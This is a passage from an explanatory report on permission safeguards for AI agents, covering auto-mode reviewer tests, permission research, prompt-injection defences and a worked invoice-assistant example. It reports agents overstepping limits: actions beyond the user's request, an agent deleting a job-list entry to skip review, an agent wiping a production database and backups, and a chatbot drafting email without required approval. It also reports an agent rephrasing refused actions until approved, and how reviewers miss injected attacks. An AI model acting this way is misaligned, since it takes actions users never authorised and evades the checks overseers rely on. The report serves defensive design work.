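Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an outsider. The table shows the results for the fast filter alone and with the second check.

| Check | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
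|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cuts false alarms from about 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless calls, but it also lets through some calls that the filter correctly flagged. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would make auto mode useless for long tasks.

Auto mode missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, a false-negative rate of 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 5.7% rate is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but it was measured on attempts that Anthropic generated for the test.

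The interval for the overeager actions also accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same set to tune the fast filter, and the reviewer may do worse on cases that weren't used to design it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

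All 52 actions would have run without any review, so auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched approvals off. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action carefully, and advises against using it to replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. The test can't measure how auto mode compares with careful human review, because employees had refused some of the 52 actions, which biases the comparison in favour of the humans.

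### A harder test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target uncertain. They wrote 128 prompts about deleting branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Each prompt came with a list of items the agent was allowed to change. In one prompt, a user asks the agent to cancel an old job for ticket 4812, but similar jobs belong to other tickets or other people.

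The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a false-negative rate of 81%.

Auto mode never reviewed 51 of those 115 actions because it exempts edits to files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes deleted the job's entry from the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect but skipped review. The exemption makes sense for source code, which a programmer can restore. It is riskier in projects whose files control running systems, where undoing an edit may not undo its effects.

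The reviewer also did poorly on the actions it did check. It allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%). The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% without any permission checks. The difference is four tasks out of 128, and Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the gain could easily be chance.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, which is rarer in everyday work. But their test does show a drawback of withholding tool results, since a reviewer that never receives the list of jobs can't check who owns them. The reviewer was more likely to block broad commands than precise ones aimed at the wrong item, though this partly reflects the mix of tasks.

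### Auto mode against 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and developers using the API still had to opt in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the change as a way to run longer tasks and catch more dangerous commands. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, points out that a default also affects people who never thought about the choice. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, later versions start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor unless someone has chosen another mode.

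Anthropic supported the change with an experiment, which ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* describes. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to do coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

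| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's earlier approval figures couldn't provide. By reducing the number of requests, a sandbox might keep people closer to the initial 17%, but they would still approve more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands.

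The testers probably had less at stake than programmers working on their own computers, and may have been less careful. Anthropic also chose plainly dangerous commands, which are easier for an automated reviewer to catch than Ji and colleagues' cases, where the danger depended on who owned a job. The experiment measured how people ordinarily respond to requests while busy with something else. A programmer who stops to study each command would surely catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how many more.

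Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary one.

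In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more facts about what it was protecting, such as whether a project was public and how its data should be handled. Apollo then tested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so the share missed in ordinary use may be quite different.

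The trial suggests that a reviewer can receive useful facts from a trusted source without reading everything the agent has read. The same approach might help with Ji and colleagues' job lists, if the system that runs the jobs told the reviewer who owned each job. No one appears to have repeated their test on the improved version.

### What happens after the reviewer objects

OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines a sandbox with an automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex still works inside its sandbox, and the reviewer reviews only actions that need to cross the sandbox's boundary. If the reviewer wrongly approves one of these actions, the sandbox still restricts everything else.

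OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it checks. Like users' 93% approval rate in Claude Code, this rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through. OpenAI measured safety separately, on partly synthetic data, because its staff's sessions contained too few dangerous actions.

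When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reason and finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. It stops after repeated refusals, partly because it might otherwise keep rephrasing an action until the reviewer approved it.

A developer could instead send every action the reviewer objects to straight to the user. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer settled eight of the 18 actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. People refused those seven only 53.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for people who judged every action, but with groups of 44 and 34 people, a difference this small could be chance.

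The reviewer removed almost half of the requests with little apparent loss of protection. It also added little protection, even though it had correctly picked out every action that deserved a second look. The requests described each action neutrally, so users didn't learn that the reviewer had objected. Stating the objection might have led to more refusals.

Returning the reviewer's objection to the agent avoids relying on a distracted user, but it can frustrate a user who wanted the action. This is a small problem if the agent can finish the job another way, and a larger one if the reviewer blocks the only way to finish it.

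### A passport and three kinds of traveller

Vonk reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. The gap suggests that people engage more with a decision about the whole task than with one about a single command. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because many rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

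Permission set in advance relies on these broader decisions, but the right limits depend on the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a product that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This limit suits a traveller who books directly with airlines, but it prevents someone who uses a specialist travel agency from completing a booking. It also gives too little protection to someone who never wants an agent to share their passport number.

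The developer can't choose one list that suits everyone, because adding travel agencies would help one of these users and expose another. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals that instead let permissions differ between users. They divide each system into three steps: specifying the user's wishes, deriving a rule from them, and enforcing that rule when the agent acts.

A traveller might set the limit by writing "share my passport number only with airlines and my visa agency". Six of the proposals accept ordinary language like this. Others offer a fixed menu, such as "always", "once" or "never", or require structured rules or program code. A menu is easy to use but may not include the choice the traveller wants, and few travellers could write the code.

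The system then has to turn the sentence into something it can check, such as a list of approved web addresses. Some proposals have a language model do this. With Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask in ordinary words to let the agent see July's calendar, and a language model turns the request into a formal permission. The user can inspect and change the permission before it takes effect, which gives them a chance to catch a misunderstanding if they can read the formal version.

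Other systems don't require users to write policies themselves. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) predict a user's future permission decisions from earlier ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) proposes generating a new policy for each task from its context. An agent asked to book a flight might get access to the user's passport number, while one asked to tidy the inbox wouldn't. This approach takes the least effort from users, but if the model sets the limits too loosely, they may never find out.

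The software can enforce the policy by comparing each message's destination with the approved list and refusing any other address. Twelve of the 21 proposals enforce their policies deterministically, either with fixed checks like this one or by asking the user. The rest mostly rely on a language model to judge compliance or write the checking code, and an attacker may be able to influence that model.

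### When the rule is right but the label is wrong

Deterministic enforcement can still fail if the system misunderstands what a rule covers. For example, Yan built a tool that lets people set rules for broad consequences, such as "never delete anything". A language model then decides which of the agent's tools have each consequence, based on the tools' names and descriptions.

On 100 tools new to it, the model's labels exactly matched human reviewers' labels for 69%. Many of the differences were minor, since the model got the main action right for 90% of the tools. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action across all 120 tools in the collection. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the system asked the user about labels the model was unsure of, the misses fell to 11% and the unnecessary interruptions rose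 to 7%.

The model made most of the remaining errors with confidence, so asking about uncertain cases couldn't catch them. A user who had chosen "never" would have no reason to watch for deletions, and might be worse off than someone who knew there was no rule. The tools in the test also had honest descriptions, but a malicious tool could have a description that makes it look harmless. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

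Developers could reduce this problem by having people label the most dangerous tools and treating every unlabelled tool as dangerous. This would be practical for a product with thirty tools, but much harder for an agent that connects to new services whenever its user adds one.

Michael and Roesner wanted systems to require little effort from users, define rules formally and enforce them deterministically. None of the 21 systems fully met all three criteria. Of the low-effort systems, five had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. This may be partly because people express their wishes vaguely, and someone or something has to interpret them before a precise rule can be written.

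A rule can also stop fitting the task while the agent is working. For example, an agent that can't book through an airline may try a travel agency instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping the user's limits in place when the agent changes its plan, and separating what the agent may do from what the user asked for. Switching to the travel agency then wouldn't entitle the agent to share the passport number with it, and permission to contact the agency wouldn't count as a request to buy a ticket there.

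### Frequent requests or a hidden reviewer

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They set up new accounts, granted a few permissions, gave the agents tasks under each setting, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

The researchers found that the products tended towards one of two extremes. Some constantly asked the user for approval. ChatGPT's chat mode required it for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Other products relied on a model whose decisions users couldn't inspect or control. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode would have required.

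With "needs approval" selected for email drafts, the Claude chatbot sometimes created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log confirms that the setting didn't always require approval. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July.

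An unsent draft can do little harm, and many people who had just asked for one would be annoyed at having to approve it. But users who chose "needs approval" couldn't tell which actions the software would exempt. They also had no setting to make Claude always ask, so the only way to prevent automatic approval was to block the action.

Michael and Roesner told Anthropic about this on 2 July 2026. Their paper, which cites articles they consulted as late as October, mentions no reply. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced a change to the setting either. Its documentation for Claude Code, a different product, now lists which actions the reviewer checks and which skip it.

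The criticism of automated review is also less convincing for Claude Code than for the chatbot. Michael and Roesner describe auto mode as using a language model to decide all approvals, but fixed rules settle many actions before the model reviews them. Users can also turn auto mode off, edit its blocking rules and exceptions, and list the servers and storage they trust. Codex has a visible switch for its reviewer too, but the switch applies to every tool in a session, so a user can't have automatic review for file edits and manual approval for email.

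### Taking a permission back

A standing permission that lasts longer prevents more requests, but the user is also more likely to have forgotten it. A user who let an agent delete files in a folder in March may have put something important there by September.

Claude Cowork made such permissions hard to withdraw. Its warning suggested that permission to delete files would end when the user began a new task. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had it if the user returned. They found no way to revoke it permanently except through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling Cowork. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it has changed this.

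The practical risk is limited, because an old session's permission has no effect unless someone reopens the session. But people often return to an old conversation to continue a task, and they may not remember what they allowed there. If the conversation also contains hostile text, the agent will read it with the old permission still in force.

Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others turn each decision into a lasting rule that users can't prevent or reverse, so one careless approval could keep authorising actions indefinitely.

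A working "remove" button can still mislead users when permissions overlap, as they can in *AC4A*. If a user grants an agent access to October's calendar and later to the whole year's, removing the October permission changes nothing, because the permission for the year still covers October. *AC4A* makes the user responsible for noticing this. A clearer design would let the user ask whether the agent can still read October's calendar, and would then list every permission that allows it.

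Many programmers had given Claude Code standing permission to run any Python program, which spared them constant requests. In auto mode, that permission would let the agent run almost anything without review. Claude Code therefore suspends permissions it recognises as this broad and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code layout. ITmedia reports that the suspended permissions return when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad permissions will always be incomplete.

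### Six designs and three simulated users

Yan compared three ways of handling permissions with real people. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built six permission assistants, the components that decide when to involve the user and what to do with the answer. They compared these assistants in *Janus*, a system for testing the same agent with different assistants. Each assistant ran in three scenarios with three simulated users.

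No assistant did best in every situation. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from an AI model could make decisions easier for users. The results depended on how the simulated users behaved, and Brigham and colleagues conclude that designers must account for permission fatigue. A design that asks many questions may look excellent when simulated users answer each one attentively but much worse when they get tired.

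One of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule, which should reduce later requests. But according to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit the next. Brigham and colleagues give an example that would cause this problem, in which someone asks an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. If the user approves and the assistant concludes that relatives may have family information, it could, without telling the user, give that information to the next person who claims to be a cousin.

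Janus and Anthropic's experiment tested different kinds of decision, which may explain why Janus treats user input as valuable while people in the experiment added almost nothing to auto mode. A reviewer can recognise an obviously dangerous command without any information about the user, but it can't work out from a message whether the sender is really the user's cousin. A product could therefore leave dangerous commands to the reviewer and save its questions for facts that only the user knows. Brigham and colleagues used synthetic responders, so their results can't establish how well real people would answer those questions, but people would at least be equipped to answer them.

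## How do developers decide which safeguards a deployment needs?

Developers have no agreed formula for choosing among sandboxes, automated reviewers, warnings and confirmation requests, but there is broad agreement on where to start. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarise more than 80 replies to a US government request for advice on agent security. Many of the replies recommend giving agents as little access as possible, enforcing limits outside the model, and requiring more human oversight where more is at stake. Put in order, this advice becomes a procedure:

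1. List everything the agent can read and do.
2. Mark the inputs that an outsider can write.
3. Rank the possible harms by size and by whether anyone can undo them.
4. Remove access that the job doesn't need.
5. Add limits that software enforces whatever the model decides.
6. Place confirmation requests where the user can judge the action.
7. Test the whole product, then monitor it.

The order saves work. For example, a developer doesn't have to design a confirmation request for sending mail if the agent can't send mail.

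### An assistant that reads mail and enters invoices

In an invented example, a furniture maker with twelve employees uses an assistant to read the shared mailbox, draft replies to customers, and enter suppliers' invoices into the accounting program for payment. The quickest way to set it up would be to give it the bookkeeper's login. The table shows what that login would allow the assistant to do and how much of that access the job requires.

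| What the bookkeeper's login allows | Can an outsider write this material? | What the assistant should have |
|---|---|---|
| Read every message | Yes | Customer enquiries and invoices only |
| Open attachments | Yes | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Open links in messages | Yes | No |
| Read the supplier list | Not directly | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | – | No |
| Send mail | – | Drafts only |
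| Enter invoices | – | Yes, with limits |
| Release payments | – | No |
| Keep notes between sessions | Yes, if they draw on mail | No |

Outsiders can't edit the supplier list, but they might use a forged email to persuade an employee to change a bank account on it. Hostile text saved in the assistant's notes could also take effect long after passing any filter, as Anthropic (2026) warned in its submission to the US government.

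The worst likely harm is a payment to a fraudster, which could cost the firm thousands of dollars it never recovers. A leak of payroll records might cost less, but nobody can reverse it. An invoice entered twice is a minor problem if the bookkeeper deletes the duplicate before it is paid, and staff can discard a bad draft.

Whether a harm is reversible depends partly on how the deployment is designed. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Recovery would have been much easier if there had been backups in storage that the agent's credentials couldn't reach.

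Telling the assistant to ignore payroll messages doesn't remove its access to them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to apply their existing access rules when the agent retrieves data, before anything reaches the model. For the furniture maker, a mail rule could keep payroll and password-reset messages out of the folders the assistant reads.

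The assistant should also have its own login. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that an agent using someone else's login can reach everything that person can, and that nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. He also recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. He was discussing changes to a company's computing infrastructure, but the same division works for invoices, with the assistant entering them and the bookkeeper releasing the money.

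The remaining actions need limits in ordinary code. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the recommendations of Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, including lists of permitted tools, limits on the rate of financial transactions, and checks on the format of each request. The accounting program could reject an entry unless the supplier is on the list, the bank account matches the record, the invoice number is new and the amount agrees with a purchase order. It could also accept no more than 30 entries a day. These rules slow some honest work, since a new supplier's first invoice will always need a person.

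A payment is a good point to ask the bookkeeper for confirmation, because the bookkeeper knows what the firm has bought. Once a week, the bookkeeper checks each invoice's supplier, amount and purchase order, and releases the payments. If a message announces a new bank account, the bookkeeper calls the supplier on a number already on file, because a reply to the message might go to the fraudster. The agent can read messages and write drafts without approval, since interrupting the bookkeeper for these steps would do more harm than good.

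The developer then attacks the finished product, because testing the model alone would miss a faulty check on bank accounts. The test should include invoices with hidden instructions, invoices with altered bank details but no hidden instructions, and several hundred genuine invoices to measure false alarms. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that fixed tests can give overly optimistic results, so testers should adapt their attacks to the defences they encounter.

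The developer can also release the product gradually. Anthropic first gave its Chrome agent to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned to build safeguards before expanding access. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend recording at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the alarms, although the agent runs with untuned alarms until then. During that month, the bookkeeper could check every entry against the original invoice. Afterwards, a rejected bank account or a sudden jump in entries should alert someone who can switch the assistant off.

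### The same model with no accounts

Suppose the furniture maker also uses the same model in an agent that summarises public web pages about timber prices and has no access to accounts or files. Outsiders write everything it reads, so it may encounter more attacks than the invoice assistant. But a successful attack can do little except spoil the summary, perhaps by adding a false price or a link to a phishing site.

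This agent needs a temporary sandbox and a rule against filling in forms. It should also open only addresses that came from search results, to limit data leaks through web addresses. It takes no actions that are important enough to require user confirmation. A detector may not be worthwhile either, because false alarms would remove useful pages and a missed attack usually does little harm. If the firm relies on the summaries for large purchases, someone should check the price at its source.

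Developers have to repeat the procedure when they add a feature. If the summariser could save its summaries to the firm's shared drive, an attack on the summariser could reach the firm's files.

### How much risk remains?

Even with all these safeguards, some fraudulent invoices may get through. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that the furniture maker receives 40 a year and loses $8,000 for each one it pays. The developer tests each layer separately on the same kinds of attack. The detector misses 20%, the model enters 5%, the bank account check accepts 2% because an employee had already added the fraudster's account to the supplier list, and the bookkeeper approves 50%.

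Multiplying the rates gives 40 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.004 successful frauds a year, an expected loss of $32. But the chance that every layer fails is really

P(all fail) = P(*F*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*F*<sub>2</sub> | *F*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*F*<sub>3</sub> | *F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub>) × P(*F*<sub>4</sub> | *F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub>, *F*<sub>3</sub>),

where *F*<sub>1</sub> means that the first layer fails and P(*F*<sub>2</sub> | *F*<sub>1</sub>) is the chance that the second layer fails on an attack that has already got past the first. The developer can use the separate rates only if the failures are independent, so that getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the next.

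Attacks often break this condition. An invoice with no suspicious wording is more likely to get past both the detector and the model. A fraudster who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox may have sent a message that convinced the bookkeeper to change the account on the supplier list. The same deception then defeats both the account check and the weekly review. In the table, each layer's failure rate stays the same and only the overlap between the layers' failures changes.

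| How the failures overlap | Attacks that succeed | Frauds a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers fail independently | 0.01% | 0.004 | $32 |
| The model fails only on attacks the detector misses | 0.05% | 0.02 | $160 |
| The account check also fails only on attacks that get past both | 1% | 0.4 | $3,200 |
| The bookkeeper also approves all the attacks that remain | 2% | 0.8 | $6,400 |

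The last row is the worst case, because the whole system can't fail more often than its strongest layer does. In that case, the other three layers add no protection.

Anthropic advises developers to combine different kinds of controls rather than add more of the same kind. A second detector trained on the same attacks would probably miss the same invoices as the first, but a phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on anything in the email.

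To measure the overlap, the developer has to test all the layers together, and showing that the failure rate is very low takes many tests. If none of *n* realistic attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 failed attacks, the developer can say only that the rate is probably below 1%, the rate in the $3,200 row. Supporting the 0.01% in the first row would take about 30,000 attacks without a success.

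A spending limit helps regardless of how the failures overlap. If the program rejects any invoice above $2,000 from the assistant, each fraud costs at most a quarter as much as before. An attacker could submit several smaller invoices instead, so the program also needs a limit on the daily total.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) offers a quicker first test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. Its actions need human approval or another reliable check.

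The rule is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers changes that don't send data out. The invoice assistant has all three properties, since it reads mail from strangers, consults supplier records and enters payments. The rule therefore requires something like the bookkeeper's weekly review. The page summariser has no private data, so it satisfies the rule.

The rule can prevent an agent from doing what users want it to do. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body founded by leading AI developers, applies the trifecta to an agent that reads unknown senders' mail, searches the inbox and sends messages. Limiting the agent to trusted senders, part of the inbox or approved recipients would reduce the danger. But the furniture maker wants its assistant to help answer new customers, who wouldn't be on a list of trusted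 senders. The Forum acknowledges this loss and suggests the restriction mainly for higher-risk uses.

Willison's main objection to the rule was that two properties can be enough to cause harm. An agent that reads hostile text and can edit a public website could deface the site without access to private data. The rule also doesn't distinguish small powers from large ones, so saving a draft and paying $50,000 both count as changing something.

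The rule's fallback, human approval, works only if the person approving reviews the request carefully. Most testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment approved an obviously dangerous command. A developer could satisfy the rule with a confirmation request that most users approve without reading.

### Separating reading from acting

When an agent needs all three properties, a developer can divide the work so that the part that reads hostile text can't act on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. The simplest lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions without receiving their results. In another, the model commits to a plan before it reads any outside data. Hostile text in that data can't change the plan's steps, but it can still affect the content of a message the agent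 writes.

CaMeL, a more elaborate design that Li, Zhang and colleagues describe, uses two models. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to enter this week's invoices, a privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens each message, extracts the invoice details, finds the supplier and creates an entry. A quarantined model reads the messages and supplies the details, but can't call tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse to send a payment to a bank account number that came from an email.

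In one case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a programming agent has to use a third-party code library whose documentation might contain planted instructions. In the safest design they consider, a quarantined model reduces the documentation to a description of the library's functions, in a strict format that might limit names to 30 characters. The programming agent receives only this description, which is unlikely to include a planted instruction. However, the agent also loses the explanations and examples that would help it use the library correctly.

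The invoice assistant could use the same method by reducing each invoice to a supplier number, invoice number, date, amount and purchase order. This format would leave out a request to pay half now and half in March, so a person would have to handle it. A false amount would still fit the format, so the accounting program still has to compare the amount with the purchase order.

The main criticism of designs like CaMeL is that they suit predictable tasks better than open-ended ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that developers must define the legitimate sequences of actions in advance, and that nobody has worked out how to do this for agents that accept novel and complex requests. Entering invoices follows nearly the same steps every week. But if the bookkeeper asks the assistant to deal with whatever messages arrived during a holiday, the right steps depend on their contents.

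### Who is responsible for which safeguard?

The furniture maker didn't train the model and probably didn't build the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work among five groups, and the last column applies that division to the invoice assistant.

| Group | Role in the Forum's brief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Defend models against injection, anticipate likely uses and help others add safeguards | Train the model to resist hostile instructions in invoices |
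| Deployers | Limit access, isolate the agent, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate | Build the bank account check and the weekly review |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply tools and the software that runs the agent's loop | Let the mail connector open only chosen folders |
| Third parties | Provide services the agent uses, and perhaps detect what it has authority to do | Hold an unusual payment at the bank |
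| Users | Choose what to use the agent for, and grant or revoke permissions | Decide which mail the assistant may read |

This division makes sense because it gives each group work it can do. A model developer can't know which supplier accounts are genuine, and a small firm can't retrain the model. The Forum also says guidance for each group should cover only the parts that group controls.

But a product can fail even when each group believes it has done its part. Meta, for example, said its account recovery assistant had worked as intended. The deployer is best placed to catch such gaps because it combines the components and can test them together. The brief doesn't settle who should pay when an attack succeeds anyway.

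The Forum also recognises that users differ in skill and willingness to take risks. Its brief discusses granting a permission for one task and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. This would limit what a careless user exposes, but it is inconvenient for recurring work. The bookkeeper would have to grant access to the invoices again every week, and could easily start doing so without thinking.

### What Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government

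The 80 replies answered a request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) noted that not every threat applies to every agent and asked how to assess a particular system.

In its March reply, Anthropic divided an agent into the model, its tools, the harness and the environment it runs in. It argued that the harness and environment have the most influence on how much damage results when something goes wrong, and that how strong the controls are should depend on what the agent can reach. An agent can do more without asking if its boundaries are tighter, but needs more approvals in a more open environment. Anthropic sees no single correct balance between boundaries and approvals, and says the balance differs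 across its own products.

Perplexity, by contrast, recommended that every agent have at least one deterministic layer, such as a sandbox or a list of permitted actions, that makes its decisions without a language model. Developers could decide what an agent may do by starting with roles like those companies assign to employees and adding a limit on total risk. Users could set the level of risk above which the agent has to ask them, and receive periodic summaries of what it did below that level.

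These approaches would often lead to the same design. The invoice assistant's account check would satisfy Perplexity's minimum, and Anthropic also recommends strict boundaries around agents that can do serious damage. But Perplexity's minimum doesn't specify how much a layer should block. Comet's frequent leaks in the benchmark by Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that it is hard to set firm limits for an open-ended agent.

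The companies differ more on what the government should do. Perplexity asked for a reference design that developers could use as a checklist. Anthropic wanted shared definitions, better measurement and more data sharing, and warned that technical mandates could be too narrow to be useful or too broad to be practical. It also said that product-level controls are hard to standardise from outside. Anthropic has an interest in this position because it would have to follow the mandates, but the differences among its own products also support it. A checklist could still help a small developer avoid leaving out a whole layer of safeguards.

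### Official guidance since March

The centre has since issued guidance, but mostly on a different problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is probably why the centre now appears as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

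NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. They mainly concern highly capable agents that exceed their instructions during training or evaluation, though they "may also apply to deployers". Some, such as limiting access, restricting network addresses and preparing a fast way to stop the agent, would suit the furniture maker. But the document's definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an adversary instructed the agent to take them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed.

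In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December and should inform later practice guides. NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its general security controls to particular kinds of system, including single agents and groups of agents. By early December, the centre did not appear to have published guidance on choosing controls for a particular deployment.

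Such guidance could matter even if voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their requirements.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. After a postponement, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

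An assistant that enters invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act. It could become high-risk if the furniture maker also used it to rank the job applications that arrive in the same mailbox.

### The pressure to interrupt less

Customers notice every confirmation request but rarely notice the fraud these requests prevent, so they may switch to a product that asks less often. Removing the requests makes the developer's product more convenient, but the customer may bear any loss from fraud.

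According to Anthropic's submission, large companies and regulated industries demand security before they let agents handle sensitive work. But the incentives for makers of the tools that agents connect to currently reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". A twelve-person furniture maker has much less power than a bank to demand better protection.

Commercial pressure can also affect the assumptions behind a risk calculation. Suppose the bookkeeper's weekly review takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, or $260 a year. If the four layers fail independently, the review reduces the expected yearly loss from $64 to $32, so it costs more than it saves. If the three software layers fail on the same attacks, the review reduces the loss from $6,400 to $3,200, which is far more than it costs. A developer who wants to remove the review can therefore justify doing so by assuming independence, even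 if every measured failure rate is accurate.

Developers also have good reasons to interrupt users less, including approval fatigue. Anthropic points out that if a person has to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. Whether an approval request can be dropped depends on whether another safeguard replaces it. Removing the bookkeeper's review of small payments is easier to defend if the accounting program limits the total of those payments than if the developer relies on the model to behave well.

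### What developers should publish
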